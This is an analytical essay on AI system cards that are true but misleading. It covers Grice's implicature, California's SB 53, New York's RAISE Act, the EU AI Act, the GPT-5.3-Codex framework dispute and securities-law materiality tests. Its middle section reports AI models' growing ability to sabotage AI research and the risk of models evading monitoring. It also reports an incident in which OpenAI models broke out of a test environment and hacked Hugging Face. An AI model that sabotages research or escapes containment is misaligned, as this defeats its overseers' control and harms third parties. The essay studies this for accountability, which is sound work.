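# Accurate but misleading AI system cards and how to audit for them

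## What system cards are and how true statements can mislead

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the tests found and what safeguards are in place. Some developers use an older name, model card. A risk report is narrower. In it, a developer argues how large the risk from its models is, often for several models at once. Customers, journalists, officials and outside researchers read these documents to decide how far to trust a model, and often they have little else to go on. Even when every sentence in a card is true and the card meets every disclosure rule, a careful reader can still come away believing something false about the model.

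### The documents and their readers

Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. It suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors had come to light only once the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to break results down by group and by condition, because a single average could hide a failure. They did not mean their headings to be exhaustive, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

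*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the system card to Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises where data, model and product interact, not in the model alone. *Policy Cards* (2025) defines a system card as a summary of risks, mitigations and performance for a deployed system. Developers no longer distinguish clearly between system cards and model cards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" for their models, Google mostly publishes "model cards", and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Fortune (2025), reporting that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, used both "system card" and "model card" as names for the missing document.

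OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a fairly typical recent example, has sections on training data, requests for disallowed content, images, simulated users in mental-health conversations, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and health questions. Cards for the most capable models add tests for dangerous abilities and are much longer than two pages. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, the biological and chemical tests alone take up pages 88 to 103, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies' safety testing.

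The developer writes the card, sometimes including results from outside testers. In practice, its most important reader may be another developer. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that many users of model cards build products on the model and need to know whether those products will comply with laws and standards. Lacroix, Blay-Fornarino and Mosser (2026) add auditors. All of these readers take much of the card on trust. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's card for two 2026 models in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

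These readers usually want a safety claim from the card rather than the score itself. A safety claim is a statement that the model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded, or fit to release. Most of the trouble starts when a developer turns a measurement into such a claim, a step that Samadi (2026) describes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*.

### Four properties that come apart

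People who call a system card "honest" or "accurate" may have any of four properties in mind:

- **True:** each sentence, taken alone, is true.
- **Compliant:** the card meets the disclosure rules that apply to it.
- **Complete:** nothing material is missing, where "material" means important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement or decision.
- **Sincere:** the authors believe the overall picture that they give.

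None of these guarantees the next, and the last does not guarantee the first. The cases in the table are invented.

| What holds | What fails | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| True | Compliant | The developer publishes an accurate card three weeks after the deadline in the rules. |
| Compliant | Complete | The rules require a section on cyber risk. The developer writes one and leaves out the single test that went badly. |
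| Complete | Sincere | The developer prints every important result, but opens with a reassuring summary that its authors do not believe. |
| Sincere | True | A bug in a grading script turns 89% into 98%, and the authors print the figure in good faith. |

The properties also require different evidence. An auditor can judge compliance mostly by comparing the card with the rules. Completeness is harder to judge because the auditor has to know what information exists outside the card. Sincerity is harder still because it depends on what particular people believed on a particular date.

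Gaps in model cards are common. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large 2024 analysis of model cards that found the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed frontier reports of spring 2025 with a reporting checklist and found seven items that none of them satisfied even in part. A gap makes a card incomplete in the sense used here only if the missing fact is material.

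### How a true sentence conveys something false

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker conveys by saying it, which he called an implicature. In one of his examples, a man beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver assumes both because her answer would be pointless if she thought otherwise. If she knows that the garage closed last year, she has misled him with a true statement.

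According to Grice, people draw this inference because they ordinarily assume that each party contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this assumption the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in maxims under four headings.

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
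- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

A hearer who assumes the speaker is following these maxims can work out what the speaker must think for the remark to be adequate, and takes the speaker to be conveying that too. This implicature comes from the act of saying the sentence, so it can be false when the sentence is true.

Grice's maxim of quantity matters most for system cards. Grice imagines two people planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to plan a route with, so the first person concludes that the second doesn't know which town. Readers of a system card can reason the same way and conclude, when a developer gives one broad figure, that it has no more precise or less flattering one.

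Grice also listed several ways a speaker can fail to follow a maxim. He can violate it quietly, in which case he is "liable to mislead". He can opt out openly, by saying that his lips are sealed. Or he can break it so blatantly that the audience understands what he is implying, as when a professor's letter of reference praises only the candidate's handwriting. A visible redaction in a system card is a way of opting out, because the reader learns that a result exists but not what it is. If the developer cuts the same paragraph without leaving a mark, the reader does not learn that anything is missing.

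A writer can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, such as "we did not test this in other languages". Rewording the original statement rarely helps, because another way of saying the same thing tends to carry the same implicature. So correcting a misleading passage usually requires adding a fact.

It seems reasonable for readers to assume that a system card is meant to inform them, even though its developer has a product to sell, because developers present these cards as safety documentation and want people to rely on them. A reader who takes a card for advertising will infer less from it and is harder to mislead. Grice himself was unsure why people are entitled to expect cooperation. He considered treating conversation as a sort of contract, but noticed that quarrels and letters fit the idea badly. Later theorists modified his maxims or replaced them with a single principle of communicative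 efficiency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in its entry on implicature. The argument here depends only on the gap between what a sentence means and what people take from it. Experiments on readers can measure that gap for a given passage.

### Lies, errors, half-truths, omissions and vagueness

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. Because this definition depends on the speaker's belief, someone who states a falsehood in good faith has made an honest error, as in the case of the faulty grading script. A true statement can also be a lie under this definition. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which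 he believes is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The encyclopedia gives an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call a deliberate half-truth a palter. A minority argue that Mary is lying because she means John to believe what she falsely implies, that she hasn't seen Valentino, but on the traditional definition she is only trying to deceive him.

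A pure omission leaves out information without making anything else in the document misleading. For example, a system card that never mentions chess leaves readers ignorant of how well the model plays, but not mistaken about it. Fewer omissions in system cards are pure than it might seem. If a developer writes that, on the evidence of its testing, the model is fit for release, that claim depends on everything the developer found, so omitting a bad result from any part of the testing can make it a half-truth. Courts have their own tests for distinguishing pure omissions from half-truths.

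Vagueness is a different problem. "The model has robust safeguards" is hard to call true or false, because no particular result would contradict it and each reader decides what counts as "robust". Lacroix and colleagues find that the claims in cards are often vague or imprecise, especially about safety, which makes it difficult to tell what requirement a claim should meet.

### Why "untruthful" is the stronger charge

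A system card can mislead readers even when its developer didn't intend it to. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model is probably an example. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same score as the older o1, and stated that the model had to pick one correct answer from several. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. But SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI meant to hide a gain.

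Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some think deception can also be unintentional. To show that a card is misleading, an auditor needs the text, the facts and the conclusion a reasonable reader would draw. Calling a sentence "untruthful" means that the speaker thought it was false, and calling a whole card untruthful means that its authors did not believe the picture it gave. Proving this requires drafts, messages or dated test logs. The auditor must also decide whose belief counts, since the person who wrote a section may never have seen the result that contradicts it.

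### An invented example

In a hypothetical system card, a developer writes: "On our standard refusal benchmark, the model refused 98% of harmful requests." The figure is correct, but the benchmark consists of single messages in English. The developer has also measured refusals in longer conversations, where the same model refused 71% of harmful requests. The card does not mention longer conversations.

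A reader following Grice's pattern would reason roughly like this:

1. The developer reports a refusal rate of 98% on its standard benchmark.
2. The purpose of the card is to tell people how the model behaves in use, and nothing suggests that the developer has stopped serving that purpose.
3. The figure serves the purpose only if the rate is about the same in ordinary use, or if the developer warns of the difference.
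4. There is no warning, and the developer can foresee that readers will notice there is none.
5. So the model refuses about 98% of harmful requests in ordinary use.

Step 5 is an implied claim, because no sentence in the card states it. It is badly wrong for longer conversations, where the model lets through 29 of every 100 harmful requests rather than 2.

The card is true, though it would be false if the developer had dropped the opening phrase and written only that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. Whether it is compliant depends on the rules. It complies if they require only a description of refusal testing and its results, without specifying the length of the conversations. The card is incomplete, because a company planning a tutoring service in which pupils chat with the model for an hour would want to know the 71% figure before signing a contract. Readers can't tell from the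 card whether it is sincere. If its writers knew of the lower figure and expected readers to generalise from the higher one, it is insincere. If another team ran the longer test and the writers never learned the result, they may have believed both what they wrote and the impression it gives, but the card is still misleading.

Printing the 71% next to the 98% would keep readers from assuming that the higher rate holds everywhere. A note that the benchmark contains only single messages in English would also cancel that implicature, and it would be the right correction if nobody had measured longer conversations. But this developer has measured them, and a reader who sees only the note will conclude, like the traveller in France, that there is nothing more specific to know.

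## What AI laws and codes require system cards to say

Whether the developer with the 98% refusal rate broke a rule depends on where it releases the model and what the harmful requests were about. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has its own documentation duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice spells out. Each regime lists what a developer must document and imposes some duty not to mislead. These two duties differ in scope, so a card can meet one and breach the other, or mislead readers without breaching either.

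### California's SB 53

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

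Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its "frontier AI framework". This framework is a safety policy that each large developer must write, publish and follow. A developer can satisfy the content requirement by including this information in a system card.

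The list doesn't specify how long a summary should be, which tests it should cover, or how hard the developer should have tried to draw out the model's abilities. A developer could probably meet the requirement to summarise results with one sentence per risk saying that the model stayed below the threshold. Developers also don't have to publish a report on a model that they use only internally. Large developers instead send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't obtain these summaries under California's public records law.

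The act separately bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. Because it includes misleading statements, it can cover half-truths. The act does not define "materially", and the ban doesn't require that the developer knew the statement was wrong.

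There is an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The developer whose faulty grading script turned 89% into 98% published the figure in good faith, but it would still need to show that relying on the script was reasonable, perhaps because it had run the usual checks. A developer that carefully words a sentence to create a false impression fails the good-faith condition, even if the sentence is literally true. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, amendments to the bill added this exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

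The penalty under SB 53 depends on severity, and the maximum is now $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

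SB 53 also allows developers to redact the documents they publish under it if they do so to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the act requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out a bad result without redacting anything.

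A developer can include every item on the content list in its system card and still breach the duty of truthfulness. Suppose a large developer does this and writes that its tests found the model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, but leaves out a later test in which experts with better prompts got substantial help. The provision that lets developers use a system card covers only the content list, so it wouldn't protect this developer from a charge of making a misleading statement.

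A card can also mislead without breaching either duty, mainly because "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If the requests behind the 98% figure were about scams and harassment, SB 53 does not address the omission of the 71% figure. If they included requests for help with biological weapons, the 98% figure is arguably a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and leaving out the 71% could make it materially misleading.

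A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post explaining the act, worried that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This seems right for interviews and blog posts, where companies can stay silent. It's less of a problem for system cards, since a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments somewhere, though it can still write as little as possible.

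### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version that prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. That version was stricter than SB 53 because it named omissions, but looser because it required the developer to know. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to the California law, including requirements for a published framework and transparency reports. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file the required reports or makes false statements. To the extent that the final wording tracks California's, a complete report can likewise breach the duty of truthfulness, and a misleading report can comply with both duties if it concerns something other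 than catastrophic risk.

The EU rules differ more because they require different documentation for different readers. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers who sign the Code of Practice record this information in a Model Documentation Form, which marks who may receive each item.

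Signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office for their most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk". They describe the model and its evaluations, justify their view that the risks are acceptable, and include any reports from outside evaluators. This is much closer to a full risk report than anything SB 53 requires, but the public may see little of it, because signatories agree to publish a summary only if, and as far as, doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

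| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Summary of training content; in some cases, summaries of the developer's framework and Model Report |
| **Officials only** | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Model Report; technical documentation on request |
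| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a provider for answering a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. This is the broadest duty of truthfulness in the three regimes because it covers incomplete answers. A provider that filled in every box of the Model Documentation Form with selective figures and sent it to the Commission on request could therefore be fined even though it had covered everything on the content list. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

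But the provider owes this duty to the regulator. If it sent the AI Office a candid Model Report and published a rosy summary, the Act's rule on misleading information wouldn't apply to the summary. The AI Office could compare the two, which members of the public can't do. Companies that build on the model are in a stronger position than the public. The firm planning a tutoring service, for instance, could argue that documentation giving only the 98% figure breached the content requirement by failing to explain the model's limitations.

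None of these laws displaces the older consumer and securities laws, which have their own tests for misleading statements.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. It concerned whether a developer had followed its own framework, and the developer's defence was in the system card.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its sets of tests: professional hacking challenges, real vulnerabilities in web applications,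 and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 80% of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but was treating it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

That classification has consequences under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a table of the risks and required safeguards at each capability level. For High cybersecurity, the table lists two risks. Attackers could automate and scale up their operations, and a model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxing or monitoring. The second risk arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to realise a serious threat such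 as a cyberattack, without human direction. The table also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning against a model that causes harm of its own accord, before "large-scale internal deployment", but this requirement does not mention autonomy.

On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so had broken a commitment that SB 53 now made binding. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown.

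OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any High cyber model needed the safeguards for internal deployment. It promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

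#### Which reading fits the framework better?

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" had been in the framework since April 2025, so the company didn't invent the condition after the fact. The framework also describes choosing safeguards based on how a risk could plausibly arise in a given deployment. If the risk requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard seems unnecessary.

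I think the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, though.

The column that states the requirement has no condition attached. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. On that approach, a developer whose model lacks autonomy still needs a safeguards report and makes that argument in it. A separate table entry calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry.

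At least one outside reader had read the row this way before any dispute arose. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The remark was made in passing, so it shows little beyond how the table came across.

#### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this. It relied instead on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

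The card contains evidence on both sides. The model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company. But OpenAI wrote that the simulated-network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found low rates of covert behaviour. It also found a sharp rise in the model's ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

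OpenAI treated the two capabilities differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was High. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the disagreement over wording would hardly have mattered.

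OpenAI had some protection in place, since it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for about five months. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. A reader who reached this section of the card could therefore work out most of the Midas Project's case from OpenAI's own account. That counts against a charge of concealment, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI followed its framework.

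#### What California has done since

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Its later public actions concerned a separate incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI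 over incidents involving its AI models*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Neither the Los Angeles Times article nor the announcement of the subpoena mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

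These are allegations, and they don't help settle the February complaint. The Hugging Face attack resembles the risk in the disputed row of the framework, where a model gets past the controls on its own testing, but it can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier or what OpenAI's framework required at the time.

### When a developer writes its own rules

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards and risks from internal use, but the developer decides what to promise on each. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the act basically requires developers to adopt a voluntary safety plan, communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed without violating it. Compliance therefore requires different things of each company. If a developer promises strict safeguards for every High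 model, it can break the law by skipping one, even though a competitor that promised less could legally do the same. This means a vague framework carries the least legal risk.

A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February, OpenAI instead left its framework unchanged and explained in the system card what it had meant. If a developer's account of its own intentions determines what a commitment means, the developer can narrow that commitment after discovering that a model would trigger it, without following the amendment procedure. Readers of the original framework would have had no way of knowing about the narrower meaning.

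SB 53 contains no rule for resolving ambiguity in a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project here. But a framework isn't a contract with the public, and a judge might give more weight to the developer's technical judgement. Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and company leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. An outsider who disagrees with OpenAI's reading of its framework can complain to the attorney general, as the Midas Project did, but can't sue for the penalty.

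The act's good-faith exception applies to statements, but a large developer can also be fined for failing to comply with its framework, and the exception does not cover that. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation, if it was also reasonable, could excuse its public claim to be "confident in our compliance", but it would not excuse the missing safeguards.

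An auditor who calls a card compliant should therefore identify the version of the framework in force on the release date, quote the clause, and state whose interpretation the finding relies on. Knowing when the developer adopted that interpretation also helps. A memo from before the tests would be good evidence that the developer had always understood the clause that way, while a note that first appears alongside the model it exempts would be much weaker evidence.

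## How other fields judge statements that are true but misleading

An auditor who finds the 71% refusal rate in a developer's files still has to decide whether leaving it out made the published 98% misleading or only less informative. SB 53 is little help because it bans "materially" misleading statements without defining "materially". Courts, consumer regulators and accountants have worked on the same question for decades, mostly in disputes over share sales, advertisements and company accounts. Few of their rules were written for documents like system cards, but an auditor can borrow the reasoning behind them.

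### Half-truths and silence

The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Clause (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact if leaving it out makes "the statements made" misleading. The rule applies to anyone, but only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*).

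In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company can break Rule 10b-5(b) by saying nothing. Macquarie owned a business that stored, among other things, a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit of 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that an SEC disclosure rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to report known trends likely to affect its revenue, and that breaking Item 303 was enough to break Rule 10b-5(b).

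The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that clause (b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which the speaker is silent and the circumstances give that silence no special meaning. A court has to identify a statement before it can ask what the speaker needed to add. Moab had replied that investors know what companies must report, so an omission can mislead them without any particular statement. This is a plausible description of how people read, and Grice would probably have recognised it. But the Court thought that accepting this argument would leave the words "statements made" in the rule with no effect. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

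The invented system card states that the model refused 98% of harmful requests on the standard benchmark. The missing 71% figure would qualify that statement, so leaving it out could make the statement a half-truth. If the card hadn't mentioned refusals, leaving out the figure would probably be a pure omission, even if a law required a section on refusals. An auditor could still report the missing section as a breach of that law. But to find that the card misleads, the auditor should be able to quote the sentence that the missing fact would change.

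*Macquarie* doesn't settle when a statement is misleading enough to count as a half-truth. Rule 10b-5(b) is also a fraud rule. Claims under it are "scienter-based" (Magee, King and Bezner, 2024, *SCOTUS Narrows Application of Exchange Act Rule 10b-5(b) to Half-Truths*), meaning an investor must prove a guilty state of mind, usually intent to deceive or recklessness. An auditor can use the idea of a half-truth without adopting this requirement.

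### How important the missing fact must be

The standard American test of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to take over the rest of its business. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending a deal to exchange their shares for National's preferred shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over several facts the statement left out.

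An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because companies that feared liability for every small omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. This means the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court later adopted the same test for Rule 10b-5.

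Northway did not have to show that anyone would have voted differently. By the same reasoning, the 71% figure could be material to the company planning a tutoring service even if it would have bought the model anyway, because knowing the figure might have led the company to shorten its sessions or pay for an extra filter.

One of the disputed omissions in *TSC* was an investment bank's valuation of the warrants in the deal. The joint statement reported that the bank considered the deal fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. Readers could work out premiums of 27% on preferred shares and 22% on common shares from the prices printed a few pages later. But the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each rather than the market price of $5.25, since the deal would create about 2.6 million more of them. At $3.50, the premiums were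 12% and 2%.

The appeals court concluded that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad. The Supreme Court was less sure. TSC's share price had risen after the companies set the terms, perhaps because of the deal. Using the earlier share prices and the bank's lower value for the warrants gave premiums of 19% and 14%, which might still be substantial. The Court left for trial whether readers would have calculated the higher premiums and whether the difference was material.

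An auditor who finds a less flattering number should be similarly careful. The 98% and the 71% are both correct, and omitting the 71% matters because the gap is so large. If the rate in long conversations had been 97%, readers would still have generalised from the 98%, but few would have had reason to care.

*TSC* is also useful when a developer isn't sure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Northway complained that the joint statement hid how far National already controlled TSC. The Court declined to find the omission of two job titles misleading without a trial, because the statement disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on a board of ten. But it would have found the statement misleading without a trial if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees, whether or not National really had control. Similarly, a developer that is unsure could reasonably decline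 to say that its model is dangerous, but its doubt would be a poor reason to leave out strong results suggesting that it is.

### Opinions and what they rest on

Safety claims are often opinions, such as "we believe the model is unlikely to help an attacker". The leading case on misleading opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. In its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, Omnicare said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for misleading registration statements even if they did not intend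 to deceive.

The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It counts as one only if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if it contains a false factual claim. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she sincerely believes the televisions have the highest resolution.

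But even a sincere opinion can mislead people about its basis. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company made some serious legal inquiry and that the opinion fits the information it has. The sentence could mislead if the company never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. It would not mislead merely because one junior lawyer had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. Readers understand that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence, and they take hedges and industry customs into account. They also expect more investigation behind a more specific opinion. For example, they would expect a more careful count behind "we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind "we have enough supply".

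Suppose the invented card added, "We believe the model reliably refuses harmful requests." A reader would expect the developer to have tested conversations as long as the ones people have with the model. If it hadn't, the opinion would lack the basis it implies. The developer in the example did test them, and the result contradicts the opinion, so leaving out that result is worse than not testing. If a large test of long conversations had instead found 97% refusals and a single tester still felt uneasy, the developer could leave that unease out, much like the junior lawyer's doubts.

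Justice Scalia agreed with sending the case back to the lower courts but objected to this part of the reasoning. He argued that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert's judgement about how much investigation is enough, so an expert who honestly considers the investigation adequate hasn't misled them. His objection is partly persuasive for AI, where developers honestly disagree about how much testing a safety claim needs. But his approach would let each developer set the standard for its own claims, and readers couldn't tell how low that standard was.

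The *Omnicare* majority's solution was that companies should disclose the basis of an opinion or make clear how tentative it is, which may take only a sentence or two in a system card. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.3-Codex when it wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies and expert judgement. Under *Omnicare*, that disclosure makes OpenAI's opinion less likely to be misleading, even if the opinion was wrong.

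### What changes now that Anthropic is listed

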